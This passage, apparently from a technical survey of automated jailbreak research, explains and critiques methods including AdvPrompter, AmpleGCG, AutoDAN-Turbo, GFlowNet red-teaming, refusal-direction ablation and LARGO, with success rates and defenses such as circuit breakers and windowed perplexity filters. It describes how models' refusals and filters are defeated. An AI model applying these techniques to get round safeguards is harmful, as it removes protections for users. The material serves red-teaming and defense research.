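2. **Imitation.** The software fine-tunes the attacker on the best suffixes found so far, which makes it more likely to write similar ones unaided.

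As the attacker improves, it proposes better candidates, so the next search finds better suffixes for it to imitate. Early in training, the search did worse than the gradient-based AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues, but it later caught up while testing about a fortieth as many candidates per token. The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. After ten passes through 312 AdvBench requests, the attacker writes suffixes without searching.

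### AdvPrompter with one attempt and with ten

The table shows success rates in percent on 104 AdvBench requests that the attacker hadn't seen. The GCG figures are for suffixes shared across requests, since a suffix made for one request can't be tested on new ones.

| Target | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | GCG, 1 attempt | GCG, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4 | 87.5 | 36.7 | 82.7 |
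| Vicuna 13B | 19.5 | 67.5 | 29.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 | 96.1 | 46.2 | 99.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 78.8 | 98.1 | 58.5 | 90.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 80.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

AdvPrompter is no more reliable than GCG here, but it can make ten attempts in seconds, whereas GCG takes hours to produce each new shared suffix. AdvPrompter's suffixes are also readable, with an average perplexity of 12 on Vicuna 7B, compared with more than 90,000 for GCG's.

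On Llama 2, the trained attacker almost never succeeded on the first attempt, while GCG reached 24% by running a separate search for each training request. Paulus and colleagues raised the attacker's success rate to 12.5% with one attempt and 46.1% with ten by first training it on suffixes found for Vicuna 13B. The attacker probably needs some successful examples to learn from before it can improve, and few attacks succeed on Llama 2.

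The gain from ten attempts is weak evidence of the training's effect, because repetition alone would raise a 33% success rate at least this much if the attempts were independent. When Paulus and colleagues had the untrained Llama 2 write suffixes for Vicuna 7B, its success rate also rose steadily with the number of attempts.

These scores come from searching the target's responses for refusal phrases. Paulus and colleagues repeated part of the test with StrongREJECT's grading and report that the scores fell but the order of the methods stayed the same. However, the order did change for single attempts on Mistral, where AdvPrompter led GCG by 54% to 46% under phrase matching but trailed it by 35% to 41% under StrongREJECT. Some suffixes had changed the meaning of the request, so the target gave a harmless answer that phrase matching counted as a success.

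A fast attacker is also useful for defense. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts and trained Mistral to refuse them. The attacker's success rate with six attempts fell from 93% to 2% on new requests, and Mistral's score on a general knowledge test barely changed. But when they trained the attacker further against the retrained Mistral, its success rate rose to roughly a third of the original. Part of the protection therefore worked only against the earlier version of the attacker.

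### AmpleGCG learns from suffixes that GCG discards

GCG tests hundreds of suffixes at every step and returns only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that this suffix often fails while many of the discarded ones work. The loss covers the whole desired opening, so it can be low even if the first word is unlikely. Our pancake model may be almost certain to follow "Sure" with "here is a pancake recipe", but it may still be more likely to start with "Sorry" and refuse.

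GCG's chosen suffix worked for 20% of 30 requests to Llama 2. When Liao and Sun tried every suffix the search had tested, at least one worked for 77% of the requests, though this allowed roughly 200,000 attempts per request instead of one. Each successful request had an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes. Liao and Sun used such suffixes to train another copy of Llama 2 to write its own. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up, reports that the training data had 200 working suffixes per request.

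The next table shows results on 100 new requests to Llama 2. The times cover all 100 requests but not AmpleGCG's training.

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search per request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, best shared suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, all shared suffixes kept | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
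| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |

The first row looks very poor partly because Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate GCG searches had failed even with every suffix kept.

The fairest comparison is between the two methods that tried 257 suffixes, where training raised the success rate by five percentage points. To collect the training data, Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 requests, which would have taken over 500 hours at the speed in the first row. An attacker could instead run one six-hour search, keep the 257 shared suffixes and reuse them on any request. On average, 30 of these worked per request, compared with 12 of AmpleGCG's. AmpleGCG's suffixes differed more from one another, which probably explains how it succeeded on more requests even though fewer of its suffixes worked on each.

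Liao and Sun report a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 with suffixes that AmpleGCG learned on open models. The suffixes are still gibberish, but repeating the request got them past a perplexity filter 80% of the time. A filter that checks short windows of text should be harder to evade this way.

### AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies

An attacker can also learn without changing its weights. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a chat model attacked the target repeatedly and kept written notes on what worked. The method shares a lead author with the genetic-algorithm AutoDAN but has little else in common with it.

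The system learns by comparing pairs of attempts. For example, if one prompt scored 2 out of 10 and another scored 7, a summarizer model identifies what the second did differently, names the strategy and writes a short definition. The system stores this with the two prompts, the five-point gain and an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt.

The software uses the target model's latest reply to look up strategies for the next prompt. Suppose our pancake model refuses a prompt because it "can't share family secrets". The software finds stored replies that resemble this refusal and retrieves the strategies that gained the most points after them. If the best gain was above 5, the attacker uses that strategy alone. It may combine strategies that gained between 2 and 5 points. If none gained even 2, it is told to avoid them all and think of something new. The first prompt for each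 request uses no strategy, because there is no reply to look up yet.

Liu and colleagues built the first library from 50 requests, then extended it with five rounds of attacks on HarmBench's 400 text requests. For the final test, they froze the library and attacked the same 400 requests again. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the average success rate on eight targets was 57.7%. Rainbow Teaming, which varies prompts across a fixed grid of styles and topics, averaged 33.1%, TAP 26.0% and PAIR 22.8%. The "74.3% higher" success rate in the paper's abstract is the relative increase over Rainbow Teaming, a difference of about 25 percentage points.

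AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, but a version with a smaller attacker model succeeded on only 3% of requests to Claude 2. The quality of the answers was also lower than the success rates suggest. Their average StrongREJECT score was 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming.

Several further experiments varied parts of the system:

- **New requests.** On requests from other datasets, the success rate dropped by less than 4%, so the library had not merely memorized HarmBench.
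- **New models.** Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with the small Llama 2 as both attacker and target, then used it on Llama 3 70B. The success rate was 41% with the small Llama 2 as the attacker and 59% with Llama 3 70B. Letting the second attacker add strategies of its own brought it to only 61%, so a stronger attacker helped much more than further learning.
- **Human strategies.** Adding seven strategies from published papers raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 90.2% if the library was empty when they went in, and to 93.4% if it had already stopped growing.

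Successful attacks took an average of 6.7 queries in the final test, against about 52 for PAIR and TAP. The 6.7 figure excludes the queries used to build the library, which could have numbered up to 307,500 under the stated limits. Even if building it took a tenth of that, an attacker would need nearly 700 successful jailbreaks to save as many queries as the library required.

The success rates are a better test of whether learning beats more attempts, because Liu and colleagues gave the baselines the same total number of iterations. PAIR still scored 32% on GPT-4 Turbo, about the same as the 33% in HarmBench's original results. Either PAIR can't make good use of a larger budget, which would fit its tendency to repeat itself, or this setup prevented it from doing so. In both cases, the stored strategies helped in a way that simply repeating PAIR did not.

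### Why reinforcement learning produces the same few prompts

Reinforcement learning needs no example prompts, only a score for each attempt. The usual reward for a prompt $y$ is

$$R(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{target}(y)}\left[T(y, z)\right]$$

where $z$ is the target's response and $T$ is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how harmful it is. The attacker learns to write prompts with the highest average reward.

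Maximizing average reward does not encourage variety. Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The attacker maximizes its average reward by always writing the first, although the second is nearly as good and may reveal a different weakness. The question writer that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had lost variety in this way.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, measured the collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to attack the chat version of the same model, and had each attacker write 1,024 prompts. They counted any harmful response as a success, as Perez and colleagues did. To count distinct attacks, they grouped successful prompts with similar meanings.

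| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning (no training) | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a diversity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

An attacker trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, wrote more than 900 successful prompts, but they amounted to three distinct attacks. Adding a bonus for prompts that differed from earlier ones produced about one more distinct attack and cut the success rate by more than half. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained with reinforcement learning in stages, found many more distinct attacks. Its success rate was low, but Kwon and colleagues used it as released, without training it on this target, so that rate is not a fair measure of the method.

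Paulus and colleagues had also tried PPO, which failed in a different way. The attacker learned to jailbreak Vicuna for one request but not for requests in general. They point out that the attacker has to choose among 32,000 tokens at every step and that very few suffixes earn a good reward. Finding any prompt that produces a harmful response is much easier.

### GFlowNets: sampling in proportion to reward

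With a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, the aim is for the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than write the best prompt every time. For the three prompts above, the probabilities would be 50%, 44% and 6%.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) introduced this approach to jailbreak research. Its method has two stages because a GFlowNet alone proved hard to tune. The first stage trains a GFlowNet and collects the high-reward prompts it writes during training. The second fine-tunes the original language model, as it was before the first stage, on those prompts.

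The usual training loss for a prompt $y$ is

$$\left(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\right)^2$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the attacker writes $y$, and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so the software has to learn an estimate of $Z$ during training. According to Kwon and colleagues, bad estimates make the training unstable and can cause the same collapse that GFlowNets are meant to prevent. They therefore compare prompts in pairs:

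$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log \frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

Here $Z$ cancels out. If two prompts have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 and the attacker writes them equally often, the loss is $(\log 4)^2$, or about 1.9. It falls to zero when the attacker writes the first prompt four times as often as the second. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker is the same under both losses.

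They also add two filters. One ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may only be noise from the target or the classifier. The other gives zero reward to any prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable, because the classifier gave gibberish a harm score of 0.2 to 0.3 and attackers learned to get that reward easily.

The fluency filter mattered at least as much as the new pairwise loss. Neither loss produced any successful attacks without fluency control. With the older loss, replacing a conventional penalty for diverging from the original model with the new filter raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

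Stable-GFlowNet's more varied prompts were also more useful for defense. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still worked. When they instead trained the target to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, almost none of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts worked.

It is less clear that the training found more distinct attacks than extra sampling would have. The untrained attacker produced about 26 successful prompts, which included 21 distinct attacks. At that rate, it would need to write around 6,500 prompts in total to find 134 distinct attacks, or somewhat more because of repeats, and a small model can do that quickly.

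On gpt-oss-20B, a larger model that none of the attackers had trained on, the untrained attacker found 78 distinct attacks, close to Stable-GFlowNet's 90. Their success rates were about 9% and 51%, respectively. The paper's table labels these as 0.09% and 0.51%, but 0.51% of 1,024 prompts is only five, too few to contain 90 distinct attacks. Training clearly made each query more likely to succeed, which matters most when queries are expensive.

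*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains attackers for the broader task of making a target show any behavior that matches a written description, such as a particular false claim. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with further rounds that include direct preference optimization. In one test, an attacker trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 75.5% with 25 samples per description, so the later rounds could add at most 24.5 points.

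### LIAR: many samples and no training

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an attack can work using sampling alone. The attack, LIAR, uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to continue the harmful request with up to 30 tokens of ordinary text. It draws $N$ such continuations, sends each to the target as a suffix to the request and keeps the one that works best.

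Beetham and colleagues prove that sampling $N$ suffixes from GPT-2 and keeping the top-ranked one falls short of the best possible attacker by at most a constant divided by $N - 1$. Going from 11 samples to 101 therefore cuts the bound to a tenth. The constant measures how much the best attacker's choice of suffixes differs from GPT-2's. The gap is measured on a scale based on how suffixes rank against one another, not on the success rate, so even the top-ranked suffix may fail if hardly any of GPT-2's suffixes work on a target.

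The 2026 paper claims a speed-up of 10 to 100 times over earlier suffix attacks. The 2024 preprint, *LIAR*, had described a drop from hours to seconds. GPT-2 took 0.078 seconds per suffix, or about 8 seconds for a hundred, while GCG took 15 minutes for one. A summary measure in the 2026 paper seems to contradict the speed-up, since it gives 10.2 minutes per percentage point of success for LIAR and 18.1 for GCG. The LIAR figure appears to be an error, because it can be reproduced only by entering 0.078 seconds as 0.078 minutes. The correct value is about 0.18 minutes, which makes LIAR 100 times as fast as GCG on this measure.

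However, this leaves out the time the target takes to reply, and LIAR needs a hundred replies per request. At the 0.19 seconds per reply measured on Vicuna 7B, LIAR's advantage shrinks to about 30 times. Those replies were only about 30 tokens long. Replies of 150 tokens took 1.6 seconds each, which would reduce the advantage to about five times.

LIAR's success rates depend on a search for refusal phrases in these short replies, which favors the attack. A random continuation can change the question. If GPT-2 extends "Share a pancake recipe" with "book that you enjoyed", the pancake model can recommend a book, and the judge will count that as a success. Plain requests repeated 100 times succeeded only 7% of the time on Vicuna 7B, so the suffixes do have an effect, but some of it may come from changing the subject.

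Since AdvPrompter started from the base version of Llama 2, the same model without training provides a direct test of what the training adds. These are success rates in percent on Vicuna 7B, as measured by Beetham and colleagues:

| Model that writes the suffixes | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, trained as AdvPrompter | 26.9 | 84.6 | 98.1 |
| Llama 2 base, untrained | 11.6 | 54.8 | 97.0 |
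| GPT-2, untrained | 12.6 | 53.1 | 97.1 |
| Llama 2 chat, untrained | 32.9 | 40.3 | 41.4 |

Training more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt, but after 100 attempts the difference was about one of the 104 requests. The chat version of Llama 2 had the best first attempt and then barely improved, probably because its suffixes were too similar to one another. Beetham and colleagues found a similar result with PAIR. With a limit of 90 queries per request, 30 streams of three turns succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 93% for 90 separate first attempts.

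AdvPrompter outperformed LIAR on some harder targets. With 100 attempts per request on Llama 2, AdvPrompter succeeded on 29% of requests and LIAR on 4%. On GPT-4.1, an AdvPrompter trained only against Vicuna reached 62% and LIAR 37%, but the two were within three percentage points of each other on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

Beetham and colleagues put AdvPrompter's training time at 22 hours. In that time, LIAR could instead try roughly 2,800 suffixes on each of the 104 requests, if the hardware is similar and the replies are short. On Vicuna 13B, LIAR would need fewer attempts than that to beat AdvPrompter, since it reached a 99% success rate with 1,000 attempts and AdvPrompter reached 95% with 100. On Llama 2, LIAR reached only 9% with 1,000 attempts, so even 2,800 would be unlikely to match AdvPrompter's 29%.

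## 2025 to 2026: attacks that search a model's latent space

GCG, PAIR and AdvPrompter all search among words or tokens. Some newer attacks instead search among vectors, either the embeddings that enter a model or the activations that its layers compute from them. Researchers call both "latent space". Vectors are much easier to optimize than words, but a chat service accepts only text, so an attack on one must ultimately produce text. How useful these attacks are depends largely on how much of the advantage of optimizing vectors remains in that text.

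### Why vectors are easier to optimize than words

Suppose each word's embedding is a single number $x$ and the attacker's loss is $(x-6)^2$. An attacker who can enter any number can start at 1 and follow the slope in small steps to 6, where the loss is zero. If the input must be a word, the attacker can use only the numbers in the vocabulary, say 1, 4 and 9. The best of these is 4, with a loss of 4, but the slope at 1 doesn't show where the words are. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and a suffix has many positions, so rounding every vector to its nearest word can ruin an attack that worked with the unrounded vectors.

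Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, measured how easy the problem becomes without words. They appended between one and 20 free vectors to a request and adjusted all of them at once with the rule

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(e^{t})\right)$$

where $e^t$ stands for the vectors after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the target is likely to begin with the desired opening, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Every number in every vector moves up or down by $\alpha$, whichever should reduce the loss. An attack on a single request took nine steps on average to get the opening, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens.

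The same vectors can also work for many requests. After 90 steps on 130 AdvBench requests, one set of vectors got Llama 2 to comply with 93.6% of the remaining requests, compared with 88.8% after fine-tuning the model for 50 steps to remove its refusals. Both figures come from searching the responses for refusal phrases.

In another experiment, they attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. This version answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, so the knowledge was evidently still there. However, the attack got credit if any of its attempts on a question produced the right answer. Under the same rule, randomly sampling 100 answers per question from this version reached 27.8% without an attack.

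A user can't enter such a vector in a chat window, because the service looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table and the user can only choose rows of that table, not vectors between the rows. An embedding attack therefore requires a copy of the weights on the attacker's own computer, and someone who has the weights can also edit them.

### The refusal direction and circuit breakers

One such edit comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one:

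$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and position. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions without otherwise changing the model much. To remove it, they subtracted from every activation $x$ the part that lies along this direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if the refusal direction is the vertical axis, the activation (4, 3) becomes (4, 0).

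Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13 open models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker can make the change permanent by applying the same subtraction to the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $5 in computing and needed no examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of requests, about the same as under GCG. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 23% with its default system prompt and 80% without it, and an attacker with the weights can leave the prompt out. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed.

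Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to examine how an adversarial suffix works, though they tested only one adversarial suffix on one small Qwen model. Harmful requests produced activations that pointed strongly in the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix made little difference. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked like those of harmless requests. The components that normally contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

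Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control it. *Minionese* also reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering with any of them had similar effects on how much the model refused.

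Defenders can act on activations too. Circuit breakers, a 2024 defense also known as representation rerouting, link the internal features of harmful output to an interruption, so the model stops partway through a harmful answer. In principle, this should work regardless of the prompt.

### Four designs

Jailbreak attacks use vectors in several ways. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) changes the embeddings of the request itself. *LARGO* (May 2025) optimizes vectors and then has the model put them into words. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) replaces words in the request and uses the model's activations to choose the replacements. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) uses the vectors of a separate model to decide which suffixes to try on the target.

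| Method | What the search changes | Access to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Embedding Optimization | embeddings of the request | weights, with vectors as input | vectors that work only on the attacker's own copy |
| LARGO | embeddings of a suffix | weights, with vectors as input | readable suffix |
| LatentBreak | words of the request | activations | reworded request |
| GASP | choice among generated suffixes | text only | readable suffix |

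### Prompt Embedding Optimization changes vectors, not text

Schwinn and colleagues left the embeddings of the request alone and added new vectors after it. Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO) changes the existing ones. If $E_0$ contains the original embeddings, $E$ the altered ones and $y$ the desired opening, PEO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid E) + \lambda \lVert E - E_0 \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the vectors close to their starting values, so that the model still processes them as the same request. They stay so close that replacing each vector with its nearest token gives back the original text exactly.

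Li and colleagues describe the attack as invisible at the prompt surface, but that doesn't help an attacker against a chat service. If someone types the unchanged request for a pancake recipe, the service looks up the original embeddings and our pancake model refuses. The attack works only where the attacker can feed in the altered vectors directly, so the methods to compare it with are fine-tuning and removing the refusal direction. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) blends a harmful request's activations with those of a similar harmless one, and it has the same limit.

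PEO makes up to four passes per request, each with 100 steps. If the response still contains a refusal phrase after a pass, the next pass restarts from the original embeddings with a longer desired opening that includes the beginning of a numbered list or a heading. The longer opening is meant to stop the target from agreeing but then giving no instructions.

The table compares PEO with the 2024 embedding attack on 520 AdvBench requests. The judge columns count a response only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both classify it as harmful. All figures are percentages.

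| Target | PEO, judges | 2024 attack, judges | PEO after one pass, phrases | PEO after four passes, phrases | 2024 attack, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 59.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 38.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6 | 18.1 | 62.1 | 88.3 | 82.7 |

PEO led by a wide margin in the judges' count. GCG reached between 8% and 38% on the same models. PEO led by less on 320 HarmBench requests, where its 95% confidence interval overlapped with the closest rival's on two of the four models.

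It is less clear that PEO's lead comes from changing the request's own embeddings. Measured by phrase matching, PEO's first pass did worse than the 2024 attack on three of the four models, and its later passes made up the difference. The rival attacks had only one pass each. Phrase matching is a poor measure, but it is the only one Li and colleagues report for each pass. A fairer test would let the 2024 attack retry its failures with the same longer openings.

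The two measures also give very different results. On Llama 3.2, the 2024 attack scored 83% by phrase matching and 18% by the judges. Phrase matching even counted a response as a success when Llama 2 answered a request about explosives with a list of flour, water, salt and baking soda. On Qwen3, phrase matching undercounted successes because harmful answers often contained words such as "illegal", which the phrase list treats as refusals.

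### LARGO puts vectors into words

LARGO starts with free vectors, like the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, but ends with text. For a request $q$ and a desired opening $y$, it looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; -\log p(y \mid q, z)$$

where $z$ is a block of vectors that takes the place of a suffix. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The software adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, which makes the desired opening more likely.
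2. It places $z$ inside a prompt that asks the same model to put the vectors into words. The model answers with ordinary text.
3. It appends this text to the request and sends both to the model. The attack succeeds if the reply agrees and contains no refusal phrase.
4. If the attack fails, the software looks up the embeddings of the new text and uses them as the next starting point for $z$.

Against the pancake model, the optimized vectors might make "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" almost certain. But when the model is asked to express those vectors in words, it might write a paragraph about a school timetable. The paragraph may not have the same effect as the vectors, which is why the method needs the loop. Each new round starts from vectors that correspond to real text, so the search may gradually find vectors that keep their effect when put into words.

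The successful suffixes read like unrelated prose. One resembles an arithmetic problem about reading speeds. To test whether any long, irrelevant passage would confuse the target into answering, the researchers also had the models generate text from random vectors. The success rates below are percentages.

| Vectors | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Phi-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
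| Optimized | 42.0 | 51.0 | 79.0 |

The optimized vectors clearly add something that fluent but arbitrary text lacks. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the optimized version gets a new suffix to try in every round, and the comparison is fair only if the random version had as many tries.

An answer counted as a success in these tables can lack harmful content. One example the paper presents as a successful jailbreak is a program whose name suggests malware, but the part shown schedules a meeting, a detail apparently taken from the suffix.

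### Testing the claim of 44 points

The abstract of *LARGO* claims a lead of 44 points over leading techniques, including AutoDAN. That is the gap over AutoDAN on Llama 2 13B, where LARGO succeeded on 51% of requests and AutoDAN on 7%. AutoDAN wasn't the strongest competitor on the smaller Llama 2, as these results on 200 AdvBench requests show, in percent:

| Method | Phrase matching | StrongREJECT |
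|---|---|---|
| LARGO | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| GCG | 39.0 | 25.5 |
| AutoDAN | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| AdvPrompter | 2.0 | 2.0 |

LARGO's lead over GCG is three percentage points, or six requests out of 200. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be almost ten points in either direction. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 2,000 requests per method. Under StrongREJECT, the stricter judge, the lead is 2.5 points, with a margin of about nine. These results don't show that LARGO is better than GCG on this model.

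LARGO's lead over AutoDAN is larger, but it depends on how well AutoDAN performed in this comparison. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported 61% for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, more than three times the figure here.

The paper also lists 200 requests from JailbreakBench, but that benchmark has only 100 harmful behaviors, plus 100 harmless ones. It is unclear where the other 100 requests came from. If they were the harmless ones, the JailbreakBench results would overstate the attack's success, so the AdvBench results are safer to rely on.

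LARGO succeeded more often with longer suffixes. On Llama 2 7B, its success rate was 13% with suffixes of 50 tokens, 19.5% with 100, 42% with 200 and 65% with 300. At 300 tokens, LARGO would beat the GCG result above by a wide margin, but GCG's standard suffix has only 20 tokens. A fair comparison would also give GCG a longer suffix or the same amount of computation.

The evidence for LARGO is stronger on readability and transfer. Its suffixes had an average perplexity of 65 on Llama 2 7B, far below the usual values for GCG. When the researchers tried successful suffixes on other open models, LARGO's worked more often than GCG's in eight of nine pairings. The exception was Llama 2 13B to Qwen2.5 14B, where GCG's rate was 12.5% and LARGO's was 8.8%. The best result was 31%, from Llama 2 13B to the 7B version, and most of the others were below 20%. The counts were also small. The rates of 13%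 and 5% from Llama 2 7B to 13B appear to represent 11 of 84 suffixes for LARGO and 4 of 78 for GCG.

A variant of LARGO optimizes one suffix for ten requests and tests it on 200 others. The suffix succeeded on 20% to 22% of them, compared with 5.5% to 9.5% for GCG with the same suffix length and number of training rounds. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. However, the published pseudocode scores each round's suffix on the test requests and returns the best one. Selecting the suffix this way inflates the result, so the success rate on new requests is probably lower.

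*RAID* (2025) describes an attack that, like LARGO, optimizes a continuous suffix and then turns it into fluent text. Its loss includes a term that pushes the activations away from the refusal direction. A decoding procedure chooses the words, whereas in LARGO the model itself translates the vectors into text.

### LatentBreak swaps words

LatentBreak never creates a vector that it has to translate. It edits the request as text and uses the target's activations only to decide which edits to keep. The aim is to bring the request's activation close to the center of harmless requests, which Mura and colleagues calculate as

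$$\mu = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{h \in D} z^{(l)}(h)$$

where $D$ is a set of 128 harmless prompts and $z^{(l)}(h)$ is the activation of prompt $h$ at layer $l$. They chose the layer separately for each model by experiment. The attack then looks for a version $p'$ of the request that minimizes

$$d(p') = \lVert z^{(l)}(p') - \mu \rVert_2$$

without changing what the request asks for.

The software goes through the request word by word, and GPT-4o mini suggests up to 20 replacements for each. The software keeps a replacement if it reduces the distance and GPT-4o mini confirms in a second check that the meaning is the same. After going through all the words, the software sends the request to the target, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If not, the software starts another pass, up to 30 in total.

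This two-dimensional example uses invented activations. The center of harmless requests is at (1, 1).

| Version of the request | Activation | Distance | Same meaning? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal your pancake recipe | (4, 5) | 5.0 | original | – |
| Disclose your pancake recipe | (5, 5) | 5.7 | not checked | no |
| Share your pancake recipe | (4, 4) | 4.2 | yes | yes |
| Share your breakfast recipe | (2, 1) | 1.0 | no | no |
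| Share your hotcake recipe | (3, 4) | 3.6 | yes | yes |
| Share your hotcake method | (3, 2) | 2.2 | yes | yes |

"Breakfast" brings the activation closest to the center, but the pancake model could answer with a porridge recipe. Without the check on meaning, the search would drift toward requests that really are harmless. After this pass, the software sends "Share your hotcake method" to the pancake model. If the model still refuses, the next pass starts from that wording.

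LatentBreak is closely related to the refusal direction, which also uses the average activation of harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues change the activations themselves, whereas LatentBreak only reads them and changes the prompt's wording, so anyone could type the finished prompt into a chat window. But the search needs access to the target's activations, and Mura and colleagues leave open whether the prompts transfer to closed models.

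The attack also takes more computation than its short prompts suggest. A 12-word request has up to 240 candidate replacements per pass, or 7,200 over 30 passes. The target model has to process each one, but it needs to write a full reply only once per pass.

### Why an average hides a spike

Mura and colleagues tested the attacks against a stricter perplexity filter. A prompt of 100 tokens might have 90 tokens with a loss (negative log-probability) of 3 and ten consecutive tokens with a loss of 9. Its average loss is 3.6, so its perplexity is $e^{3.6}$, or about 37, which is similar to that of ordinary text. The perplexity of the ten unusual tokens alone is $e^{9}$, or about 8,100.

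The windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023 divided the prompt into fixed blocks. If the ten unusual tokens fall half in one block and half in the next, each block has an average loss of 6 and a perplexity of only about 400. The new filter moves its window forward one token at a time, so one window always covers the whole spike. For a window of $W$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{MaxPPL}_W = \max_{t} \; \exp\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1} \ell_{t+i}\right)$$

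where $\ell_{t+i}$ is the loss of token $t+i$. Mura and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and set the threshold to reject 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts.

The next table gives success rates, in percent, on 159 HarmBench requests before and after filtering. The simple adaptive attack, which had done best in JailbreakBench, combines a long template with random search. The last two rows are for models protected by circuit breakers.

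| Target | Plain request, before | GCG | Simple adaptive attack | AutoDAN | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 32.7 → 0 | 57.9 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 10.7 → 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 → 0 | 91.2 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 28.3 → 23.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.0 | 89.9 → 0 | 84.9 → 3.1 | 89.3 → 0 | 74.8 → 66.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 79.3 → 0 | 82.4 → 3.1 | 61.6 → 0 | 87.4 → 83.7 |
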